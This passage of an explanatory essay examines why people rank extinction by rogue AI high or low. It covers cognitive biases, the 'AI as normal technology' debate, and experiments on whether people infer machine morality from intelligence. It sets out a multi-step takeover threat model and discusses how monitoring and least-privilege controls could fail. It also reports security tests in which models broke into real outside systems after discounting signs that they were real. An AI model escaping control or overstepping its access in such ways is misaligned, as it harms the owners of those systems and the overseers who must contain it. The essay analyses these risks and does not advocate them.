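These incentives exist, but there are also incentives to play down the danger. A company that sells AI benefits if customers and regulators think AI is safe. A researcher who has spent years calling the danger science fiction may feel obliged to stay consistent. Ng says openly that he strongly favours the AI community and open source. He also concedes that individual motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance matter most.

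Ng's charge is least convincing when applied to people with nothing to sell. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had an incentive to be accurate, and they still thought AI more likely than nuclear war or engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Among specialists, the tendency of worried people to enter the field is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty.

### Biases that lower the estimate

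Other biases would make people underestimate the risk of rogue AI. One is the illusion of control, which leads people to expect more success from their own efforts than the odds justify. A 1996 review covered 53 experiments on it. If a developer puts the chance of losing control at 5% when it should be 20%, their overall risk estimate will be a quarter of what it should be, even if the other three factors are right.

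Developers may be particularly vulnerable to some biases. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure to them, as a 1989 review of 208 experiments confirmed, and developers spend months with their systems. Software teams also seem prone to persisting with a failing approach because they have already invested heavily in it. In Carbone and colleagues' survey, both groups of workers showed optimism bias, the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others, and those in information technology showed it more strongly. This bias applies less neatly to extinction, which would kill everyone, but a developer could still believe that the danger comes from a rival's system rather than their own.

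People also neglect scale. Many studies of how people value public goods have found that intuitive judgements often change little when the size of a problem changes tenfold or a hundredfold. Someone with no feeling for the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 could overestimate or underestimate a risk. The effect on concern is easier to predict, because the death of everyone may not feel much worse than the death of a tenth of humanity. A person who treats those outcomes alike has little reason to ask which hazard could kill the last survivors, the question on which the tournament's forecasters put AI ahead of nuclear war.

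Sandman thinks people find it hard to see a risk as both terrible and very unlikely, so they concentrate on one and overreact or underreact. Suppose one hazard kills 50 people a year across a country, and another has a 1-in-10 chance of killing all 5,000 people in a neighbourhood within a decade. Both kill 50 people a year on average, but the second is far more upsetting. Sandman believes that people mostly consider a risk serious because it upsets them, which should make them overrate catastrophes. But if a catastrophe is larger than any they have seen or heard of, they may treat "extremely unlikely" as "impossible". Fear can also become so unbearable that people deny the danger, as he thinks many did with nuclear war at the height of the Cold War.

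### Does bias explain the rankings?

Far more Americans picked nuclear war than AI as a likely cause of extinction. If dread and unfamiliarity determined the public's ranking, rogue AI should be near the top, because it would be at least as hard to control as a nuclear war and is much less familiar. These biases may have made AI rank higher than it otherwise would have, but something else would still have to explain why it ranked below nuclear war.

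A general fear of technology also doesn't explain why some people judge rogue AI likelier than other catastrophes. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which examines whether Americans' views of AI are related to their worries about driving safety, notes that people who feel threatened by one technology tend to feel threatened by others. Such people would give higher estimates for many hazards and would have no particular reason to put AI first.

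The tendency to doubt that unprecedented things will happen fits the public's ranking better. Nuclear bombs have destroyed two cities, and an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs, but no AI has escaped human control and killed many people. The polls did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the public ranks AI low partly because of a bias that makes people less afraid.

The people who rank AI first are mostly forecasters and specialists, so a theory of bias has to explain their judgements. Dread didn't seem to affect the experts in *Rating the Risks*, whose judgements had no relation to any of the nine scales. But they could rely on death counts, which AI specialists can't, so dread may have more influence on estimates for AI. Availability may too, because someone who studies AI failures all day can easily imagine another. But nuclear specialists spend their days thinking about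 nuclear war, and in the tournament their estimates of extinction risk exceeded the superforecasters' by almost as large a factor as the AI specialists' did. Thinking constantly about a danger might therefore raise the estimates for both AI and nuclear war without changing which is higher.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Proof that someone's fear of AI came entirely from *The Terminator* would not make AI any safer. Similarly, a man who fears heights because of a childhood fall may still be standing on a loose ledge. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief just because of its origin.

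The origin does matter if the feeling is the person's only evidence. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% and wonders whether to treat their dread of AI as a warning. If they would feel it equally strongly whether or not AI was dangerous, the dread is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 1%. If they would have a 90% chance of feeling it in a dangerous world and a 60% chance in a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 1.5%. Discovering a bias can cancel that increase, but it is no reason to go below the original 1%, which has to be judged on other evidence.

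Dong, Conway and colleagues, who study reactions to AI in various occupations, reasonably hold that some fears are legitimate and others may come from psychological barriers. Telling them apart requires examining the machines as well as the people. For example, anyone who thinks bias inflated Carlsmith's estimate should be able to say which of its six probabilities are too high. The two 40% figures are plausible candidates, since Carlsmith had little data for either. We should be equally suspicious of a low estimate from someone who likes AI or cannot bear to think about extinction.

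## The view that machine competence is overrated

Some sceptics accept that a competent enough rogue AI would be deadly, but doubt that any machine will be that competent. They suspect that people who expect a takeover overestimate what machines can do. Anyone who imagines an AI that plans almost perfectly and carries out every plan without mistakes will also imagine it winning, so much of their risk estimate follows from that one assumption.

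Small differences in a machine's assumed reliability greatly change its estimated chance of taking over. Suppose a takeover requires 20 steps, such as copying the system to outside computers and getting money, and a failure at any step lets people stop it. A machine that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing the plan, while one that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance. A real system might be able to retry a failed step, but some failures would alert people and make the later steps harder.

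### Trust before a machine fails

One explanation for such faith is the machine heuristic, which leads people to trust a result because a machine produced it. The heuristic is often a good rule. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted human health and behaviour about 10% better than human forecasters on average. But a person who learned the rule from calculators and weather forecasts may also apply it to tasks that are nothing like calculation, such as outwitting a government.

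Many people also seem to expect automation to make no mistakes, which would be natural for anyone who thinks of a computer as doing sums. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 226 people to define an algorithm, and 42% described it as mathematics or calculation and another 26% as a step-by-step procedure.

Logg and colleagues also measured how much people's trust in advice depends on whether they think a machine produced it. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the true figure) and let them guess again. Participants who read that the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who read that it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore go up to 152 pounds if the advice was attributed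 to an algorithm and 149 if it was attributed to people.

The label had a similar effect when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% versus 21%) and how much one stranger would like another (38% versus 26%). In another experiment, 39 of 52 people chose to get advice from an algorithm rather than from another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment, and the researchers wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

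This is a real preference for machines, but it is far from blind faith. In the photograph experiment, people who thought their advice came from an algorithm still ended up closer to their own first guess than to the advice, even though it was almost perfect.

### Trust after a machine fails

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people can lose this trust quickly. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and had to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each close prediction.

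Across five studies with 2,367 participants, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had just watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and compare it to a driver who forgives their own bad detour but stops trusting a satnav after the same mistake. This aversion cost participants money, because the model was more accurate than people in all five studies.

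The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model make a mistake, chose it more often than they chose a human. Both findings could arise because people expect machines not to err, so they trust an untested machine and then react badly to its first error. When Logg and colleagues repeated one of these control conditions with 403 people, participants preferred the algorithm less strongly over their own estimate than over a stranger's, so some apparent distrust of machines is confidence in one's own judgment.

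Neither team asked about AI takeover. Their algorithms were averages and statistical formulas that produced a number, which people were free to ignore. But the little evidence there is suggests that faith in machines isn't the main reason for high risk estimates. If it were, the people with the most faith should give the highest estimates. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Yet forecasters and specialists are more likely than the public to rank AI first among causes of extinction.

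Algorithm aversion could also make people underestimate the danger. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a court case may conclude that AI is incompetent, and may still believe that after newer models have improved.

### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case against overrating machines in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Their case does not depend on psychology. They expect AI to transform society about as much as electricity or the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades, and with people still in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that by "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that it is trivial.

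Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of "superintelligence" has "clouded our ability to reason clearly" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). They replace it with two concepts, capability and power, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A brilliant prisoner has a lot of capability but very little power, while a mediocre president has the reverse. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish says the dispute is mainly about how the two are related. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will inevitably be more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that this depends on what institutions allow the system to do.

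They also doubt that machines will outperform people by a huge margin at most tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes tasks by what limits human performance. People are limited at chess by computation, which machines have plenty of, but medical research is limited by knowledge, which often has to come from slow experiments. He concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess". If he is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between a superintelligence and a chess program is misleading, because extra thinking would not bring the same advantage in a struggle for power.

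*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a detailed reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. It accepts that some tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome, but sees no reason to think humans have reached it. The fastest human runs at about 25 miles per hour, and nobody would infer that this is the speed of light. The group also mocks the objection that intelligence is too vague to compare, citing a parody paper that uses similar arguments to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. "Larger" is also vague when comparing a person with a long thin snake, but a jumbo jet is still larger than both.

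This reply is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't refute the distinction between capability and power. A mind far above the human level would still need the means to carry out its plans.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the slowest. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around electric power.

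Numbers of users can therefore overstate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. The essay cites a sepsis-detection tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users matter more than the most cautious ones. Hospitals may hesitate to buy a sepsis detector, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without institutional approval. It also thinks the most important adopters are governments, armies and the AI companies themselves, which can use a new model the day they finish it.

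Slow adoption limits the power people give to machines more than the power machines might take. A system that nobody has connected to the electricity grid can't misuse that connection, but it could still try to break in. Kapoor and Narayanan accept something similar about human criminals in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. They write that their argument from slow adoption concerns jobs, and that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. They rely instead on resilience to protect against misuse. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, and measures to build it include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. A rogue AI would resemble an attacker more than an organisation adopting AI, so slow adoption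 is only a partial defence against it.

### Ordinary control

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim about safety is that people can control AI without first giving it good aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They have in mind methods that engineers already use: auditing a system before release and at intervals afterwards, monitoring it so that people can step in when it behaves unexpectedly, and giving it only the access it needs for its task (the principle of least privilege).

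The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is close to the human level, but expects them to fail later. It compares them to computer security, where a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies know this, so they check whether their own staff are loyal as well as setting security rules. On this view, a much more capable AI would be like a spy on the staff, and its aims would matter no matter how good the security was.

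Both sides could be right about the machines they have in mind. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would probably contain a system that its overseers can understand and outthink, but they give much less reason for confidence if the system understands the controls better than its overseers do.

Their forecast also depends on what people choose to do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) discussed a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He said this would be dystopian even if the systems had good aims, and that governments should prevent it. He and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". People could agree with the prescription and still expect companies to ignore it.

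This disagreement is mostly about the third and fourth of the four factors in a risk estimate. The person who expected very competent machines put extinction by rogue AI at 3.8%. If that person still thinks such a system is 95% likely to arrive and 20% likely to have harmful aims, but lowers the chance that control fails from 50% to 5% and the chance that extinction follows from 40% to 10%, the estimate drops to about 0.1%, even if they expect the machine to be just as clever as before.

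Narayanan and Kapoor would not endorse that figure or any other, because they think nobody has a sound basis for calculating one. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They do not put nuclear war in this category. If the distinction holds, it is a reason not to rank rogue AI above nuclear war, no matter how high the forecasters' numbers are.

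The AI Futures Project objects that forecasts of nuclear war are also personal judgements. It cites two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed tenfold. It compares dismissing speculative risks to dismissing Covid in early 2020, when some commentators thought a pandemic depended on too many unproven assumptions to worry about. The objection is fair, since not knowing whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero. But nuclear forecasters have more history to reason from, so their estimates are somewhat better supported.

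### The record at the end of 2026

Machines have become more capable than many sceptics expected. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the eureka moments behind great scientific discoveries, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it jointly with Claude, the company's AI. A computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that they certified the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

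Narayanan could reply that mathematics suits AI because a computer can verify the answer, and he did say in the keynote that AI is much better at such tasks. But the most famous open problem in mathematics is a very large exception to "nowhere close".

He and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it harder to believe that human persuaders are already close to the limit of persuasiveness, though it doesn't quite refute the prediction, since people who give to charity may not be acting against their own interests.

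Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *At a glance* lists their August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which is based on two case studies. Two months later, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a separate coding agent ran the experiments, and it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Choosing experiments well is only part of AI research, but it requires judgement. Narayanan maintains that even full self-improvement would not quickly transform the world, because a new drug, for example, would still need years of clinical trials.

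The evidence on business fits his view better. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37%, as one would expect if organisations change much more slowly than models do. But this is weak evidence about rogue AI, because a system can be dangerous without raising anyone's profits. *AI is not normal technology* objects more generally that a technology unlike earlier ones may still have gradual effects at first.

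Narayanan's work on reliability bears more directly on whether an AI could carry out a takeover. His team tested models released by three leading companies over about 24 months. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A system that scores 70% could always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it could fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. The second kind of system would complete the 20-step takeover about once in 1,250 attempts. That is some comfort for now, but a capable planner might avoid the steps it was bad at, or run many copies and need only one to succeed.

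Nearly all the evidence that machines have exceeded sceptics' expectations comes from set tasks. With the Riemann hypothesis, for example, somebody chose the problem, nobody was trying to stop Claude from solving it, and a wrong step would have done no harm. A system trying to take power would have to act against people who were resisting it, often without a second chance, and would have to manage without their help to keep power. A sceptic can therefore accept every result from 2026 and still doubt that a takeover would succeed, although it would be unwise to rely on machines staying bad at the tasks involved.

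A few incidents in 2026 bear more directly on the question of power. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that the systems were real. The cases show that current models can get into systems that nobody meant them to enter. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the cases, so they show little about how long a model that was trying to hide could keep its access.

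## Experiments on whether people infer goodness from intelligence

Someone who accepts that machines will become very capable still has to decide what goals such machines would have. Philosophers disagree about whether goodness comes with intelligence, but most people have never read their arguments, and psychologists have tested what people assume without them. People who read that an AI is more intelligent usually rate it as more moral, though sometimes only slightly. They rarely rate it as less dangerous, and in several experiments they rated it as clearly more dangerous.

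The most direct evidence comes from nine studies that Myers and Everett published in June 2026, with 3,895 British participants in total, all recruited through Prolific. They pre-registered the studies, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. (Their supplementary file lists one study as an exception, but also links to a registration for it.) In all but the last study, participants gave ratings from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

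### Expert forecasts and a vaccine

In Pilot A, the first of four pilot studies, 331 people each read one of two accounts of what experts expect from AI. In one, experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human. In the other, they expected that AI would not become smart in the way people are, except perhaps in a thousand years. Participants then rated how trustworthy, dangerous and moral near-future AI would be, with morality defined as how far AI would support ethical values that humans agree are important.

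People who read the optimistic account expected AI to be more moral (3.20, against 2.57 in the other group) and more trustworthy (3.80 against 3.26). They also expected it to be more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05), which was the largest of the three differences. Trust and perceived danger can therefore increase together. A person may rely on a very capable AI to get an answer right and still worry about what it could do if it turned against people.

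Even the optimistic group expected AI to be less moral than a human. On a separate scale from −3 (much less moral) to 3 (much more), they rated it −1.16 on average, compared with −1.65 in the pessimistic group. The groups' different views of the danger may not be due only to the AI's intelligence. The optimistic account also said that superhuman AI might arrive "far sooner than we think", and the question was about near-term AI, so some participants may have been reacting to the date instead.

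Pilot B replaced AI in general with a fictional system called OmegaAI, whose developers said it could help design vaccines. Some of the 374 participants read that experts had tested OmegaAI and found it brilliant, and that in minutes it had proposed a vaccine much like one that had taken scientists years. The others read that it had produced plausible-sounding nonsense, including proteins that do not exist. Participants rated the brilliant version higher on morality (3.65 against 2.72) and much higher on trust (4.63 against 3.10). They rated it slightly lower on danger (4.07 against 4.39), but Myers and Everett calculate that the data are equally consistent with a real difference and with no difference.

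The story described OmegaAI as both helpful and intelligent, so the ratings don't show which quality people were responding to. Participants may have thought well of it because it might save lives, and distrusted the other version because a machine that makes up proteins is dangerous in a medical laboratory, whatever its aims. Myers and Everett recognised this problem and described intelligence in general terms in the later studies.

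### Upgrading the same machine

In Pilots C and D, participants rated OmegaAI, read about a breakthrough that greatly increased either its intelligence or its morality, and rated it again. This design lets researchers compare each person's second rating with their first.

In Pilot C, OmegaAI started out roughly equal to ChatGPT and became "super intelligent". Participants' average rating of its morality rose only from 3.22 to 3.46. When OmegaAI instead had a breakthrough in morality, the rating rose from 3.18 to 5.08, an increase about eight times as large. People seem to treat intelligence as a weak sign of goodness.

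The intelligence upgrade also raised the danger rating from 4.06 to 4.89 and lowered trust slightly, from 3.82 to 3.64. The fall in trust is weak evidence by itself, but it is an exception to Myers and Everett's statement that greater intelligence increased trust in all their studies.

Pilot D described a system closer to what people who fear rogue AI have in mind. The system began as a crude attempt at a general, autonomous AI, often worse than existing chatbots, and became a superintelligent agent. Morality rose from 2.68 to 3.12 and danger from 3.92 to 4.81, much as in Pilot C, but this time trust also rose, from 2.96 to 3.37. The different starting points may explain this, since an upgrade makes a barely working system useful but mainly adds power to one that already works well. Myers and Everett did not test this explanation.

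Making the machine more moral did not make it seem safer in either pilot. The danger rating went from 4.10 to 4.12 in Pilot C and from 3.90 to 4.05 in Pilot D, and chance could easily explain both changes. This counts against the assumption that people would stop worrying about AI if they thought it meant well. Perhaps participants did not quite believe in a "super moral" machine, or thought that a well-meaning one could still do harm.

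### OmegaAI and Tom

In their five main studies, Myers and Everett compared OmegaAI with a man called Tom to test whether people infer goodness from intelligence in both humans and machines. In Study 1a, 695 people read that experts had rated either Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and were told to assume the experts were right.

Participants rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI as more moral than the unintelligent one (3.49 against 2.55), and they did the same for Tom, a human (4.85 against 4.25). But the unintelligent Tom still scored well above the highly intelligent OmegaAI, so being human raised the ratings more than being highly intelligent did.

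Intelligence made almost no difference to how dangerous OmegaAI seemed (4.39 versus 4.38). Myers and Everett write that intelligence made Tom seem less dangerous, but in their supplement his average danger rating rose slightly, from 3.18 to 3.40, which could be due to chance.

Describing the agent as moral reduced ratings of danger much less for the machine than for the man. An extremely moral Tom scored 1.98 for danger, compared with 4.54 for an immoral one, while OmegaAI's score fell only from 4.69 to 4.01. Even when people supposed that the machine was extremely moral, they put it at the middle of the danger scale, two points above an equally moral man. If supposing that a machine is good reassures people so little, the smaller amount of goodness they infer from its intelligence should reassure them even less.

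Study 1b, with 739 participants, again used upgrades. A breakthrough in machine learning took OmegaAI from very low intelligence to very high, and a pill did the same for Tom. The upgrade raised OmegaAI's morality rating from 2.43 to 3.54, but Tom's only from 3.99 to 4.22. It also made Tom seem more dangerous (from 3.34 to 3.98), while OmegaAI's danger rating barely changed (from 4.49 to 4.51).

Myers and Everett find it remarkable that people link intelligence with morality more strongly in machines, since there are better reasons to expect the link in humans, who depend on cooperation. They suggest that people regard human morality as intuitive, so that a dim person can be good, but think that a machine would have to work out what is moral. Participants may also have already assumed that Tom was fairly decent, so that learning about his intelligence gave them little reason to change their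 minds.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Participants may have taken "moral" to mean "good at telling right from wrong", and an intelligent machine probably would be better at that. If so, their answers don't show that they expect the machine to care about doing right, which is what matters for rogue AI.

Studies 2a and 2b therefore divided morality into moral competence and moral motivation. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation covered concern about avoiding harm, motivation to help others, and fairness. Participants also read a narrower definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. This definition is close to the one in the orthogonality thesis and does not imply that the agent's goals are good.

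Even so, many participants evidently expected a more intelligent machine to have better motives as well as a better understanding of ethics. In Study 2a (353 people), the highly intelligent OmegaAI scored 4.01 for moral competence and 4.03 for moral motivation, compared with 2.08 and 2.77 for the unintelligent version. In Study 2b (362 people), an upgrade raised OmegaAI's competence score from 2.22 to 4.73 and its motivation score from 2.76 to 4.51. Tom's motivation score rose about half as much, from 3.94 to 4.78.

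Studies 2a and 2b are also exceptions to the finding that people consider even an intelligent AI less moral than the average person. In the four pilots and in Studies 1a and 1b, participants still rated the AI below average after its intelligence increased. In Study 2a, they rated it about average on both competence and motivation, and in Study 2b, slightly above average. The questions may partly explain the difference. For fairness, participants judged whether the agent was motivated to be "unbiased and impartial", which many people expect of any machine because of the machine heuristic.

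In Study 3, 365 participants read about an upgrade from very low intelligence to superintelligence and rated directly how it would change each trait, using a slider from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). For OmegaAI, they expected moral competence to rise by 19 points on average, moral motivation by 14, trustworthiness by 18 and danger by 13. For Tom, they expected similar increases in moral competence and motivation, but increases of only about 4 points each in trustworthiness and danger.

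In Study 3, people who expected a larger improvement in motivation also tended to expect a larger gain in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. Among people who expected the same change in motivation, those who expected a larger gain in moral competence expected slightly less trustworthiness. They may have been wary of a machine, or a man, that understood morality better without caring about it more. These are correlations, and the ones for danger and moral competence are weak, but they fit the idea that people look for good intentions and not just moral knowledge.

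### Other explanations for the link

One possible explanation is the halo effect, people's tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others. Myers and Everett argue that it can't fully explain the results, because it should improve all ratings alike. Instead, intelligence affected ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation, and often made the target seem more dangerous. The halo effect could still account for part of the results.

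Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who rates a machine's morality, reads about an upgrade and then rates it again may feel that the rating ought to change. This is a reasonable worry about the upgrade studies, especially Study 3. It applies less to Pilots A and B and Studies 1a and 2a, which also found the link but showed each person only one description.

Alternatively, people may assume that a company able to build a brilliant machine would also make it safe. Myers and Everett consider this less likely because the upgrades concerned only intelligence, but participants could easily imagine responsible developers without being told about them. The assumption would also be roughly accurate for many current chatbots. Myers and Everett worry, however, that if voters and politicians believe intelligent machines are automatically safe, they may stop demanding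 the work that makes them safe.

People don't infer goodness from every kind of intelligence. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues, in which people associated superhuman mental ability with immorality when humans had gained it through brain technology. People may find enhancing a person more unnatural than improving a machine. Still, Tom's pill in Study 1b raised his morality rating slightly, so the details of the story seem to matter.

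### Why the danger rating moves in different directions

The table shows the average ratings of AI in the first eight studies, either before and after an upgrade or in the low-intelligence and high-intelligence groups. For Studies 2a and 2b, the morality column shows ratings of moral motivation.

| Study | AI at the lower level of intelligence | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Never matches humans in the near future | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
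| Pilot B | Fails at vaccine design | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | About as good as ChatGPT | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | Crude autonomous AI | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Study 1a | Very low intelligence | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b | Very low intelligence | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | Very low intelligence | 2.77 → 4.03 | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
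| Study 2b | Very low intelligence | 2.76 → 4.51 | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

People rated more intelligent machines as more moral in every study. Ratings of danger rose with intelligence in three studies, hardly changed in three and fell slightly in two, though the evidence for both falls is weak. Myers and Everett explain the mixed danger ratings by saying that a more intelligent machine could do more harm, but people also expect it to have better motives. Which effect is stronger varies between studies.

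Another possible reason is that the danger question did not distinguish harm caused by a machine's mistakes from deliberate rebellion. The first danger rating was between 4.38 and 4.68 in the studies that began with an obviously poor system, and between 3.92 and 4.06 in Pilots A, C and D, which began with something closer to existing AI. Greater intelligence would make a poor system less likely to blunder, which could hide a growing fear of what it might do on purpose. This explanation doesn't fit Study 3, where the machine started out very unintelligent and participants still expected more danger as it became more intelligent.

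If the explanation is broadly right, Pilots A, C and D are the best guide to how people react to the prospect of superintelligence, because the public is already familiar with AI that works fairly well. In all three, the danger rating rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points, even though participants expected the machine to be more moral.

Greater machine competence alarms some ordinary people and reassures others, a disagreement that averages can hide. In Study 3, participants' answers about how the upgrade would affect OmegaAI's danger averaged 13, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of nearly 28 points. With that average, the standard deviation could not have been so large if every answer had been zero or above, so some participants must have expected the smarter machine to be less dangerous.

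### Competent but cold

While Myers and Everett asked about an imaginary machine, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, studied people's impressions of real AI systems, including Siri, Netflix's film recommendations and the Go program AlphaGo, as well as some they invented or built. Across nine studies with 3,300 participants, they measured how competent and how benevolent the systems seemed, and they call this perceived benevolence "warmth".

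In one of these studies, 154 people rated real systems on five-point scales and, on average, judged them more competent than warm. Virtual assistants scored 3.68 for competence and 3.11 for warmth, while game-playing systems scored 3.65 and 2.66. If people inferred warmth mainly from competence, these two kinds of system should have seemed about equally warm.

McKee and colleagues found that people rated AI systems as warmer when they thought the systems' interests matched their own, and as more competent when they thought the systems acted independently. Independence is also part of what makes an AI rogue, so a machine that acts without waiting for instructions may seem competent while giving people no reason to think it means well.

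The last of the nine studies tested whether these impressions affect behaviour. Each of 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with an AI. In each round, both players received ten tokens, worth a cent each, and decided how many to give away. Each token given away became five for the other player. Both players ended with 50 tokens if they both gave everything and ten if neither gave anything, but a player who gave nothing while the other gave everything ended with 60. In the first round, people gave more to an AI that they considered warm, but its perceived competence made no clear difference. In the second, perceived warmth and competence were both related to how much people gave, warmth more strongly.

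Unlike Myers and Everett, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) varied warmth and competence independently in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. They gave each of 400 Americans ten tokens and let them send any number to another player, who would receive triple that amount and could return some of it. They described this player as a human or an AI, as a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent acting in their own interest, and as having a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10.

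Participants sent an average of 6.3 tokens to a friendly AI, the same as to a friendly human. They sent 3.5 to a selfish AI and 4.9 to a selfish human. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that competence would matter most for trust in AI, but warmth mattered far more. They suggest that people are especially afraid of AI with its own goals, though they did not measure that fear.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that greater skill raised trust in a player slightly overall, and they found no evidence that this effect depended on whether the player was friendly. People who think competence makes a badly directed machine more dangerous might send less to a skilful selfish AI than to a clumsy selfish one, but the study found no sign of this. However, each of the eight conditions had only about 50 people, and a selfish player needs no skill to keep someone else's tokens, so the study is a poor test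 of how people would regard a selfish superintelligence.

Chatbots may seem warmer than the machines people were judging a few years ago. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, such as "AI is a friend" or "AI is a thief", and used language models to score how warm each one made AI seem. Implied warmth rose by 41% over the period, and human-likeness by 34%. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people considered these models about as warm as humans and more competent. Developers also trained chatbots to be friendly, so the rise in warmth doesn't necessarily mean that people inferred warmth from ability.

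Some evidence also suggests that the link weakens for the most capable systems. *The silicon service spectrum* found that people perceive moderately competent chatbots as warmer than the least or most competent ones. If people regard a superintelligence as they regard the most competent chatbots, they might think it colder than a moderately competent one, contrary to what Myers and Everett's participants expected of OmegaAI.

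### Compassionate answers from a machine

People can also judge a machine's goodness by how it treats others. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people read short accounts of happy or painful experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. In two of the four experiments, the human replies came from volunteers at a crisis hotline in Toronto.

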